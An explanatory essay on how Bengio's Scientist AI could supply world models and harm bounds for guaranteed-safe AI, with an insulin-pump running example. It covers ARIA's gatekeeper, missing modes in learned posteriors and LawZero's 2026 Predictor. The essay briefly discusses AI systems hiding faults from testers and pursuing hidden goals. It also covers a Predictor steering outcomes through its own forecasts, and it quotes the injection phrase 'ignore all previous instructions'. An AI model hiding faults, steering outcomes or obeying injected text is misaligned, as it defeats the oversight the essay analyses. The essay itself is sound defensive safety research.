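# Scientist AI as a source of world models and harm bounds for guaranteed-safe AI

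## What guaranteed-safe AI requires and what Scientist AI offers

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system causes a certain kind of harm. Each design has a world model, which mathematically describes how the AI system's output would affect the world; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. Seventeen researchers named and defined the family in 2024. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, also proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic AI that explains observations and gives probabilities for statements instead of pursuing goals. World models are hard to build, and an AI designed to explain the world seems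 well suited to supplying them. Whether it could do so depends on the requirements that a guarantee's parts must meet.

### What tests cannot establish

Developers check large AI models mainly by evaluation and red-teaming. In an evaluation, they sample the model's answers to a finite set of questions and release it if the share of unsafe answers stays below some percentage. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) grants that both methods find faults but argues that a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users also wrap models in software that calls them repeatedly, which multiplies the untested conditions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*,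 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation.

Tests can still yield an estimated failure rate under some assumptions. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the conclusion that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing the test without one. For 95% confidence, the limit has to rise to about three failures per million miles. A bigger problem is that the estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

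The more capable an AI system is, the less reason there is to expect conditions to stay the same as in testing. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gave two reasons in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The system might hide its faults from testers, and a powerful system will probably push the world into situations that no test anticipated. She and her co-authors would like AI to develop as civil engineering did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

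In *AI Scientists*, an early plain-language version of his proposal, Bengio calls existing safety tests spot checks. He would rather check each action in context, just before the AI carries it out. People cannot keep up with that work, so a machine whose judgement of harm deserves trust has to do it.

### Definition 3.1 and its three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues (Definition 3.1) count a system as guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee for it. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges to the correct value as computation increases without limit. The world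 model must cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and where feasible it should err towards admitting too many possibilities. There may be one world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications.

Suppose an AI controller for an insulin pump resets a diabetic patient's dose every five minutes. Its world model describes how the patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. Its specification might be that the probability of a dangerously low reading on any given day stays below one in a thousand, a figure that patients, doctors and regulators would have to agree on. The verifier checks whether the controller meets this specification under the world model. To satisfy the definition, the world model has to allow for skipped dinners, illness and a sensor that drifts.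 It can include every eating pattern within some range without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier then checks them all. This is one way to handle Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without assigned probabilities.

The formal version in the paper's appendix has four ingredients.

- A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action.
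- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A specification φ gives each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates φ(π, m).

The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permitted range. For the pump, φ could be the probability of a day without a dangerous low, and the permitted range could be all values above 0.999.

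φ and V always take a world model along with the policy. If the model assumes that the patient never drinks alcohol, a proof that the controller is safe in that model doesn't cover the occasions when the patient does drink. Dropping the world model would be worse, because the verifier could then check only relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that no dose exceeds a fixed maximum, and could not establish what happens to the patient. Keeping the world model separate from the controller also allows the controller to be an uninterpretable neural network.

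Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a system meets its specification in the real world. If the proof is flawless and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump makes 288 adjustments a day, so if ε is one in 10,000, the bound is 97.2% for a day, 82% for a week and 42% for thirty days. The true probability could be much higher, because many modelling errors would not harm the patient. But a better proof cannot raise the bound, and ε has to come from outside the proof. A machine that attached calibrated probabilities to its own theories might be able to supply it.

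Some critics think the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair point, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready. An insulin pump needs the backup because switching off the insulin is also dangerous.

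### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the danger that AI agents with goals of their own could escape human control. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the scope a system has to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its designers would train it without goals and limit its outputs to probability estimates.

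Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates causal theories that explain the observed data. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. It takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because describing how something works is often far easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, for example, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. If the same is true of the world, a modest amount of real data could be enough to determine the theories, which could then generate as much artificial data as the inference machine needs for training.

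The design also separates what people write from what is true. If the pump patient's diary records a meal of 40 grams of carbohydrate, the system treats the fact that the patient wrote this as data. It has to infer how much the patient ate, which is a hidden cause of the entry.

A theory here is a complete hypothesis about how the observed data arise, and it assigns probabilities to future events. Its prior is its probability before the data come in. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to favour simplicity by shrinking exponentially with the length of the theory's description; in the usual version, it halves with each additional bit. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gave to the observed data. The posterior is the theory's probability after the data, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all theories sum to one.

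As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two theories about the pump patient. In the first, the body clears insulin at the normal rate. In the second, it clears insulin slowly, so doses build up. The second theory takes two more bits to state.

| | Normal clearance | Slow clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (relative weight) | 4 | 1 |
| Likelihood of last week's readings | 0.1 | 0.3 |
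| Prior × likelihood | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Posterior | 57% | 43% |
| Chance that the proposed dose causes a dangerous low | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The inference machine answers a question by averaging the answers of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Here the chance of harm comes to about 1 in 2,300. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1 in 100,000, which is more than forty times too low. According to Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training can lead to this mistake because a network that assigns all its probability to one of several equally good explanations scores as well as a network that spreads its probability among them.

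A weakness in this example is that the two extra bits depend on the language used to write the theories. In a language where both theories are the same length, the posteriors become 25% and 75%, and the chance of harm rises to about 1 in 1,300. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. More data would usually shrink the disagreement between languages, but data are often scarce for the actions that matter most for safety.

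No computer can list every theory about the real world, so the plan is to train neural networks that approximate the posterior and the averaged answers directly. With this approach, called amortised inference, most of the computation happens once, during training, so each later query needs little. The approximation should converge on the correct probabilities as computation increases. In early 2025 the evidence for this was still small in scale. Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

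### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's programme, directed by Dalrymple, set out to build one kind of guaranteed-safe system. Its central component was the gatekeeper, an AI that models how an agent's actions affect the world and keeps the agent within agreed specifications. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. His longer list of candidates includes control systems for medical devices.

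The original design has three AI components, each adapted from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available). The first helps people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and define the safety criteria in its terms. The second searches for proofs that the probability of violating those criteria stays under some bound, and issues each proof as a certificate. A small, formally verified program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. The third is a training process, a variant of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), that turns a powerful model into a controller simple enough for the proof search to handle. A backup controller takes over when verification of the main one fails.

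Much of this machinery is meant to let people avoid trusting AI. The mathematical models are the exception, because no checker can compare a model with the world, so Dalrymple calls for teams of humans to audit them. He treats the audited models as the root of trust for everything built on them.

His revised plan accommodates methods like Bengio's somewhat better. The first version, from February 2024, aimed for sound bounds, which are values that the true probability cannot exceed if the model is right. The revision also allows estimates of conditional probability that become correct only in the limit, provided that the system searches adversarially for worst cases. It lists amortised inference among its techniques.

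### Where Scientist AI could fit

Scientist AI could draft world models for human auditors, supply a verifier with a distribution of models, or estimate the harm of each action directly while the system runs. People would have to trust something different in each case. These options come from comparing the Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI proposals, since nobody has published a taxonomy of ways to combine them.

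Drafting is the most modest of these jobs. Scientist AI would read the physiological literature and the patient's records and propose equations for blood sugar and insulin. Specialists would correct the equations, and the gatekeeper would then use them to search for a proof. Dalrymple's plan already includes AI systems that extract mathematical models from scientific papers and conjecture new ones from data. Any capable language model could attempt this, so the case for Scientist AI depends on whether it reports its uncertainty more honestly and is easier to question. We would still have to trust the auditors, who are more likely to miss an omitted mechanism than an error in a written equation. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing human theory as a candidate, which would at least ensure that it does not overlook explanations that scientists have already proposed.

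Specialists could instead leave the competing theories unresolved and have the verifier check the controller against all the plausible ones. Definition 3.1 allows this because it admits a distribution over world models. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bengio's approach as one way to learn such a distribution and place it somewhere in the middle of their scale of world models. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a dangerous low is at most 1 in 1,000 under each of a group of theories that together hold 99% of the posterior. Averaged over all theories, the chance is then at most about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of the posterior that the proof does not cover, so covering more theories would lower the bound far more than tightening the proof for those already covered. The bound is useful only if the posterior is accurate. If a theory that deserves a high probability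 receives almost none (a missing mode), the true risk could exceed the bound, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

Bengio and colleagues most fully describe how Scientist AI would estimate harm at run time, in an arrangement they call a guardrail. Before the pump delivers a dose, Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of the safety rule, estimate the probability that the dose violates at least one of them, and block the dose if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the guardrail would block the dose in the table, whereas a system that assumed normal clearance would allow it. When the network's estimate is unreliable, Bengio and colleagues would put a confidence interval around it and apply a stricter threshold.

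This arrangement includes no proof and no human audit of each model, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. It also covers only one action at a time. A controller that stayed just under the threshold at each of its 288 daily adjustments could accumulate a risk of nearly 3% a day, so the threshold for a single dose has to be far lower than the risk people will accept over a month or a year. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They leave open whether even such a guardrail would guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

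## A learned distribution over theories as the world model

Scientist AI could draft models for auditors, supply a verifier or estimate harm at run time. Its value in each role depends on how closely it approximates the posterior over theories. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposes training a neural network to approximate this posterior. The main obstacle is that a trained network can miss a plausible theory even when its training results look perfect.

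### Theories as programs

In Bengio's design a theory can be a computer program, because programs can express any computable function. For the insulin pump, a theory might be a small simulator that takes the doses, meals and exercise so far and outputs a probability for each possible next blood-sugar reading. Bengio sets no limit on the size or form of the programs. He wants the set of theories to include the correct one, or at least the best one that a person could assemble from pieces of existing theories.

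The prior halves with each additional bit, so a program of L bits has a prior proportional to 2^−L. Suppose a simulator that ignores exercise takes 2,000 bits, and adding the effect of exercise takes 40 more. The prior odds against the longer program are then about a trillion to one (2⁴⁰). If the longer program gives each reading a probability 10% higher on average, its odds relative to the shorter one double about every seven readings, and about 290 readings cancel the penalty. The pump takes 288 readings a day, so this takes about a day.

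If the 40 bits instead describe an interaction with an antibiotic that the patient has never taken, both programs predict the past readings equally well, and the longer one remains a trillion times less probable until the patient takes the drug. Bengio argues that the correct theory must be among the plausible ones, since it explains the data best and its length should be reasonable. This argument is convincing only if the data include cases where the correct theory and simpler alternatives make different predictions, such as records of other patients who took the antibiotic.

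Published theories also get a head start because, as Bengio points out, a program can refer to a known theory by its place in the body of human knowledge instead of spelling it out. Picking one paper from a library of 100 million takes only 27 bits. This would greatly raise the prior probability of a theory that needs hundreds of bits to state, but the antibiotic interaction would still start more than a hundred million to one behind, and evidence would have to make up the difference.

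The exact posterior over all programs cannot be computed. There are 2^2,000 strings of 2,000 bits, and no general method can identify the programs that never finish running. A practical method has to find the few programs with significant posterior probability.

### Two ways to approximate the posterior

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two techniques, generative flow networks and sequential Monte Carlo. A generative flow network is a neural network that builds a theory one piece at a time and learns to produce each complete theory with its posterior probability. The name comes from an analogy with water in branching pipes. A fixed amount enters at the start and divides at every choice, and the amount reaching each complete theory must equal that theory's prior times its likelihood.

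In the earlier pump example, normal clearance of insulin had a weight (prior times likelihood) of 0.4 and slow clearance had 0.3. Suppose a third theory, in which exercise makes the patient more sensitive to insulin, has a weight of 0.1. The network first samples whether exercise matters. If it does not, the network then samples either normal or slow clearance. The total flow is 0.8, of which 0.7 goes to the branch without exercise. A correct network therefore takes that branch with probability 7/8 and then samples normal clearance with probability 4/7. This gives normal clearance a posterior of 50%, slow clearance 37.5% and the exercise theory 12.5%.

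The network learns the total of 0.8 as one more number, because calculating it directly would require adding up every theory. During training, the network builds a theory, and the training program calculates that theory's prior times its likelihood, which is feasible for a single theory. The program then compares this product with the learned total multiplied by the probabilities of the network's choices. If several sequences of choices lead to the same theory, the comparison includes a correction. Any mismatch is a training error. Once the two numbers agree for every theory, the network samples from the exact posterior.

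Because the network generates its own training examples, enlarging it and training it for longer should help even without new data. Bengio adds that training can continue at run time when a difficult case comes up. He compares this with AlphaGo, the Go program that refined its network's first guess by searching through possible continuations of the game.

The network can also learn to sample theories on the assumption that a certain action causes harm. Suppose the chance of a dangerous low from the proposed dose is 1 in 100,000 under normal clearance, 1 in 1,000 under slow clearance and 1 in 50 under the exercise theory. If the dose does cause a low, there is an 87% probability that the exercise theory explains it, so a search for dangerous theories can start with that one.

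Sequential Monte Carlo works with a population of theories, say 1,000 programs, and processes the data in batches. After each batch, it weights every program by how well it predicted the new data. It then copies high-weight programs, drops low-weight ones and usually makes small random changes to the survivors. A theory's share of the population estimates its posterior probability, and the typical error halves when the population quadruples. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the two techniques can work together, with the neural network guiding the sampler and the sampler's results training the network.

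Convergence in the limit does not bound the error in the current estimate. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 theories would omit a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 about nine times out of ten. Including it with 95% probability would take a sample of about 30,000. Theories that improbable can matter if the harm they predict is severe.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The pump examples in this table do not come from their paper.

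| Level | World model | Example for the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A controller trained on past patients, with no model of the body |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts readings in a way nobody can interpret |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A network that samples theories of blood sugar, tested against published ones |
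| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that specialists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics | A model of the pump's motor, proved consistent with mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A proof that the software never requests more than a fixed dose, whatever happens |

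Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but Level 5 makes no assumptions about the world that could be wrong. Its drawback is that few useful specifications hold in every possible world.

Bengio's proposal closely fits Level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues place it there, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks, which they do not specify. Level 4, as they define it, requires a proof that the model allows for everything that can physically happen. Such a proof is conceivable for the pump's motor but not for the patient. They point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. Levels can be mixed within one system, so designers could prove the motor's model sound and use a learned distribution over theories for the patient.

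Level 2 appears to be enough for the world model of a guaranteed-safe system. The colours in the paper's chart show whether each approach belongs to the guaranteed-safe family, may belong or falls outside it. They grade whole approaches rather than individual levels, and the accompanying discussion sets no minimum level. The introduction names Bengio's 2024 proposal among the central examples of guaranteed-safe AI.

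The requirements for the verifier are stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and write that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where a formula gives how much remains unchecked at any given time. Probabilistic inference that is correct only in the limit reaches Level 6, or Level 7 if it also searches the system's internals for likely failures. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) accepts Levels 7 to 9. A verifier based on Bengio's methods could therefore meet ARIA's requirement but not Dalrymple and colleagues' standard for strong guarantees.

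### Missing modes and other errors

A mode here is a theory with a high posterior. Bengio expects three kinds of error from a network that approximates the posterior. In the least troubling kind, the network has found the right theories but assigns them slightly inaccurate probabilities. More training reduces these errors, and developers can use the remaining training error to put confidence intervals around the estimates.

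Spurious modes are theories that the network wrongly treats as plausible. Bengio is not very worried about them, because a false theory that predicts harm only makes the system too cautious. They are also easy to catch, because the network produces the false theory itself, and checking it against the data immediately gives a correction. But if a false theory that predicts no harm takes 90% of the probability, every other theory gets a tenth of the probability it should have, and the estimated risk falls with it. Too much caution is also a problem for the pump, because too little insulin harms the patient.

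Missing modes are the dangerous kind of error, as the three pump theories show. Suppose the network never builds the exercise theory during training. It learns a total flow of 0.7 and picks normal clearance with probability 4/7. The comparison then gives 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 for normal clearance and 0.3 for slow clearance, both exactly right, so the training error is zero for every theory the network builds. Yet the network's estimate of the chance of a dangerous low is 1 in 2,300, and including the exercise theory would raise it to about 1 in 350. Drawing more theories from the network cannot reveal the mistake, because it never draws the missing one.

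### Testing the remedies

Bengio's first remedy is exploration. Developers would also train the network on theories from a source that samples more widely than the network does, much as reinforcement learning tries unfamiliar actions. This exploration involves only theories, so nobody has to try a risky dose. In the example, sampling the exercise theory once would be enough to reveal the error, because its weight is 0.1 and the network predicts a value near zero. Training would then correct the network.

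With only three theories, exploration is bound to succeed. But random exploration has practically no chance of hitting a particular 2,000-bit program, so the explorer needs guidance on where to search, and it may miss the same theories as the network. Suppose it tries 300,000 independently drawn theories and finds nothing missing. By the same reasoning as for the self-driving car, we can be 95% confident that it would find a missing theory less than once in 100,000 tries. But this bounds only how often the explorer finds missing theories, and a single program that it almost never generates could still hold most of the true posterior.

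Exploration therefore shares the main weakness of red-teaming, which guaranteed-safe AI was meant to improve on. Its advantages over red-teaming are that a candidate theory's score does not depend on a human judge and that the search can continue as long as computing power is available.

The second remedy is to have the AI consider every theory that people have written down, so that the only modes it misses should be theories that humans have missed too. Bengio would encourage the network to express its theories in a form that converts to natural language and back with little loss, so that it could also take in the scientific literature. The data would then weed out the bad theories, including conspiracy theories. An auditor can easily test part of this by taking a published theory, calculating its prior times its likelihood, and checking whether the network gives it enough probability relative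 to its rivals. The definition of Level 2 uses this test.

Published theories are rarely complete, though. A paper might establish that exercise increases sensitivity to insulin for several hours without modelling meals, illness or the sensor. A full theory has to combine many such pieces, and thirty pieces that may each be true or false give more than a billion combinations. A network could pass the test on every piece separately and still miss a dangerous combination. Humans may have no theory at all for the situations a very capable AI might create.

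Bengio also argues that because the same network would propose actions and reject unsafe ones, a theory missing from one task would be missing from the other. The AI therefore could not plan to exploit a mechanism that its theories omit. This is reassuring about deliberate harm, but the AI could still cause harm by accident through such a mechanism. For example, a controller whose model omits exercise can still give a runner too much insulin. The argument also fails if the system checks a different AI, which may have learned the missing theory independently. Guaranteed-safe AI would have this problem if it used a learned posterior to certify a separate controller.

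### How far learned posteriors have come

Most of the early evidence concerns causal graphs, which are diagrams of what directly causes what. They suit a Bayesian approach because observational data alone often cannot show which graph is correct. If patients who report stress tend to have higher blood sugar, stress may raise blood sugar or high blood sugar may cause stress. With only these two variables, both graphs can fit the data equally well, however many patients take part, so a posterior gives both some probability. In 2024 Bengio reported that neural networks had generated causal graphs "on a small scale".

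Dalrymple and colleagues took a similar view in the same year. They cited two signs that approximate Bayesian induction can be made tractable: generative flow networks that sampled causal models, and sequential Monte Carlo methods that inferred probabilistic programs as data came in. They did not say how large the problems were, which matters a great deal because the number of possible causal graphs without loops grows extremely fast with the number of variables.

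| Variables | Possible causal graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | about 2 × 10⁷² |

With five variables, a computer can list every graph, calculate the exact posterior and check whether the network has missed any modes. This is infeasible with twenty variables and the checks become indirect, so missing modes are easiest to rule out in problems small enough to solve without a neural network.

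*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that more data will not identify the correct causal model. That takes either actions or causal assumptions, and Bengio wants a system that does not act. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that an AI relying on what people have written would be indexing knowledge rather than doing science. Neither mentions that the AI can learn from experiments people have carried out, such as clinical trials. Where no such experiment exists, the posterior remains divided between causal theories. This division represents the uncertainty accurately, but the estimate of harm may then be too uncertain to use.

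The 2026 work has not removed the computational obstacle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) still describes exact Bayesian inference as typically intractable. It argues that the predictor becomes accurate as data and computation increase, but leaves corrections for finite amounts of either out of scope. For practical use, it proposes conservative margins and having the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. The paper contains no experiments.

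In the new design, the posterior also covers something different, the truth or falsehood of statements in natural language, and LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, has a new training method for it. Natural language already covers nearly everything people care about, which partly answers another complaint in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, that researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality. But a verifier needs mathematics, and a program that simulates blood sugar is much closer to what it can use than a long list of sentences with probabilities.

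Research on reinforcement learning has run into a similar limit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This is close to what a verifier would do with a distribution over theories. Delgrange reports that the method works in tabular problems, where the states can be listed one by one, but needs a lot of data and does not scale to general problems. Newer theorems extend the guarantees to deep learning but do not yet give practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

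Delgrange proposes that large language models write world models as programs in PRISM, a formal modelling language. A probabilistic model checker would test each program against the specification, and the language model would revise it in response. This is a research vision, and he concedes that the generated programs may be inconsistent. The proposal would give a verifier a model it can check, but the loop refines candidate programs without weighing all the plausible ones by their posterior probability. One of his examples shows the danger. A delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited, and its world model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. He would have the verifier mark the route as uncertified, which requires a record of where the model lacks data.

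### What the Bayesian part adds

In the LessWrong discussion of the guaranteed-safe AI paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a commenter objected that the Bayesian part of Bengio's programme adds little. If the prior is the one implicit in ordinary neural networks, sampling from the posterior is much like training several networks separately as an ensemble. If the prior is different, developers could push an ordinary network towards it during training. The commenter thought the hard and valuable work is creating predictive theories that people can interpret, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a theory implies harm.

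A defender of the paper replied that neural networks often put far too much weight on one of several patterns that fit the data. A network trained to recognise tanks may learn to tell day from night instead. Ensembles, he or she added, do not help much in practice. The defender agreed that a Bayesian learner with the same prior would behave much like a large ensemble in the limit, but named four possible advantages:

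- It might approximate the posterior with far fewer resources.
- It might be easier to prove guarantees about.
- It might be better at conditioning on very improbable events.
- Its prior might be easier to interpret or change.

The critic thought only the last of these was important, and that it didn't require Bayesian methods. The defender conceded that all four remain speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

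The point about improbable events deserves more weight than the critic gave it. Five networks drawn from the posterior would all miss a theory with a 5% share about 77% of the time. A guardrail that blocks actions above a risk of 1 in 10,000 must account for much less probable theories than that, and a network that can sample theories under the assumption that harm occurs might find ones that an ensemble of practical size would miss. The network would still have to avoid missing modes, and a missed mode is most likely to go unnoticed among theories that training seldom visits. So the Bayesian part has a clear purpose, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale where it would matter.

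The critic also objected to Dalrymple's plan on the grounds that an interpretable world model that predicts the world as well as the AI it checks is very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. For an AI that writes software, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered vulnerability, which takes nearly as much intelligence as writing the code. Extra caution would not help, because a model unable to tell the difference would have to reject every program.

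The defender answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the outputs the AI can produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. A detailed model of the human body might be enough to show whether a chemical is harmful, even if the AI that designed the chemical has learned a great deal that the model leaves out. The critic countered that the variables in a specification can depend on almost anything, and that a world model is worth building only where conventional tools fail. The defender's argument suits a problem like predicting blood sugar, which depends on fairly few causes, while the critic's suits a problem like predicting the consequences of releasing a program on the internet, which depend on many more.

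The defender's clearest example was chess, where a network can learn the rules far more easily than it can learn to play well. Statistical tests can bound the share of positions in which the network gets the rules wrong. A verifier could then prove, relative to that model, that a chess program cannot lose within a given number of moves. If the model ever mispredicted what happened on the board, the operators could shut the program down. The defender acknowledged that the program might still steer towards positions where the model is wrong. A low error rate on randomly chosen positions gives little protection against a strong player that does this.

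## LawZero's 2026 predictor and what a verifier could take from it

The 2024 design samples complete theories, written as programs. LawZero's July 2026 design still aims at the posterior, but it trains a network called the Predictor to take one statement and a context and return the probability that the statement is true in that context. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A verifier needs a model that it can follow from one state to the next, so this change in format matters to guaranteed-safe AI as much as the safety argument that comes with it.

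### Facts and claims in the training data

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote for their own purposes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that a model trained this way learns how people pursue goals through language, and learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true. Their remedy, contextualisation, attaches a source to each claim in the training data. This brings the 2025 design's separation of what people write from what is true into the data itself.

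The July paper by Bengio and colleagues sorts every record into one of two classes. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. In the pump's data, a glucose reading would be a factual observation and a diary entry would be a communication act. The mathematics assumes that every factual observation is true, so sensor drift matters. If a drifted sensor displays 110 mg/dL when the patient's blood sugar is different, only the statement about what it displayed is true.

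When a record contains a claim, training must include the truth of that claim as a hidden variable that helps explain why somebody made it. This gives the network practice at estimating what is true in subjects where the data contain only what people have said. It also limits the effect of repeated false claims. If people filled the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mostly learn more about the people who wrote the pages.

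Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually turn out to be the best explanations of what people say. One fact about a chemical can explain thousands of statements in papers and safety manuals, while a network that treated each statement separately would need thousands of explanations. The assumption is plausible where many sources could check the fact for themselves. But a popular misconception can also explain thousands of statements, so I expect the assumption to be weakest in subjects with few measurements. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero would train the Predictor from random weights instead of starting from an existing language model.

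### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an honest AI requires only a different training objective and a different way of processing the data. The objective in the July paper is a loss (a measure of training error) that is zero only when the Predictor's answer to every question in a large fixed set equals the posterior probability. The paper specifies properties the loss must have but not its formula. One required property is that questions about harm make up a minimum share of the training questions. Nobody can calculate the posterior to check the answers against it, so training would work by removing inconsistencies among the answers. For example, the probability that the patient ate late and then exercised must equal the probability that she ate late times the probability that she exercised given that she ate late.

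An honest answer, in the paper's sense, depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and can still be wrong. "Disinterested" means that training gives the Predictor no preference about what its answers bring about. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition an ordinary classifier has no goal, but it has one if its developers artificially give one class double weight.

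Consequence invariance is the training rule meant to keep the Predictor disinterested. No training signal may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when somebody uses its answers. Developers also cannot choose among saved versions of the network based on how they performed after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the loss compares those forecasts with the posterior, as it does all others.

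A small example in the paper shows that accuracy alone would not prevent steering. A marker moves one step left or right at a time along a line, and its chance of moving right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could therefore drive the marker to position 10 and keep it nearby by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

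The formal definition uses shuffles of the future to exclude this. A shuffle rearranges future events without changing the past or any prior probabilities, and swapping left and right is one example. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answer to a question and to its shuffled version, so its forecast of a right step at position 5 must equal its forecast of a left step at position −5. Steering to 10 breaks this rule, because the forecast of a right step is 3/4 at both positions, which makes the forecast of a left step at −5 only 1/4. Steering to 0 satisfies the rule, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The definition therefore excludes only preferences that change the Predictor's answer under some shuffle.

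Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained network almost certainly is not, so they require invariance only of the training process. They acknowledge that this is hard to test from the outside, and they have not worked out exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule against signals from consequences. Their analysis covers only a single training run, so it does not address a manufacturer that selects Predictors by their consequences, for example by withdrawing one after accidents and keeping another.

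### The code around the Predictor

The Predictor takes no actions. A separate program, the Scaffold, calls it, uses tools such as search, and decides what to release. The Scaffold may also call an ordinary, untrusted AI agent and have the Predictor check its proposals. This design is supposed to keep any goals in code that auditors can read, although an untrusted agent would still have its own. New documents must go through contextualisation before they reach the Predictor, so a web page that contains "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but it does not rule out attacks on the contextualising software. They leave the safety of whole agents built this way to later work.

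The Scaffold also runs the guardrail. Its designers describe a harmful event H in words. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it does not. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

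The July paper compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The Scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more. For rare harms, the increase is close to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two risks, so an α of 0.69 blocks any answer that would at least double the risk.

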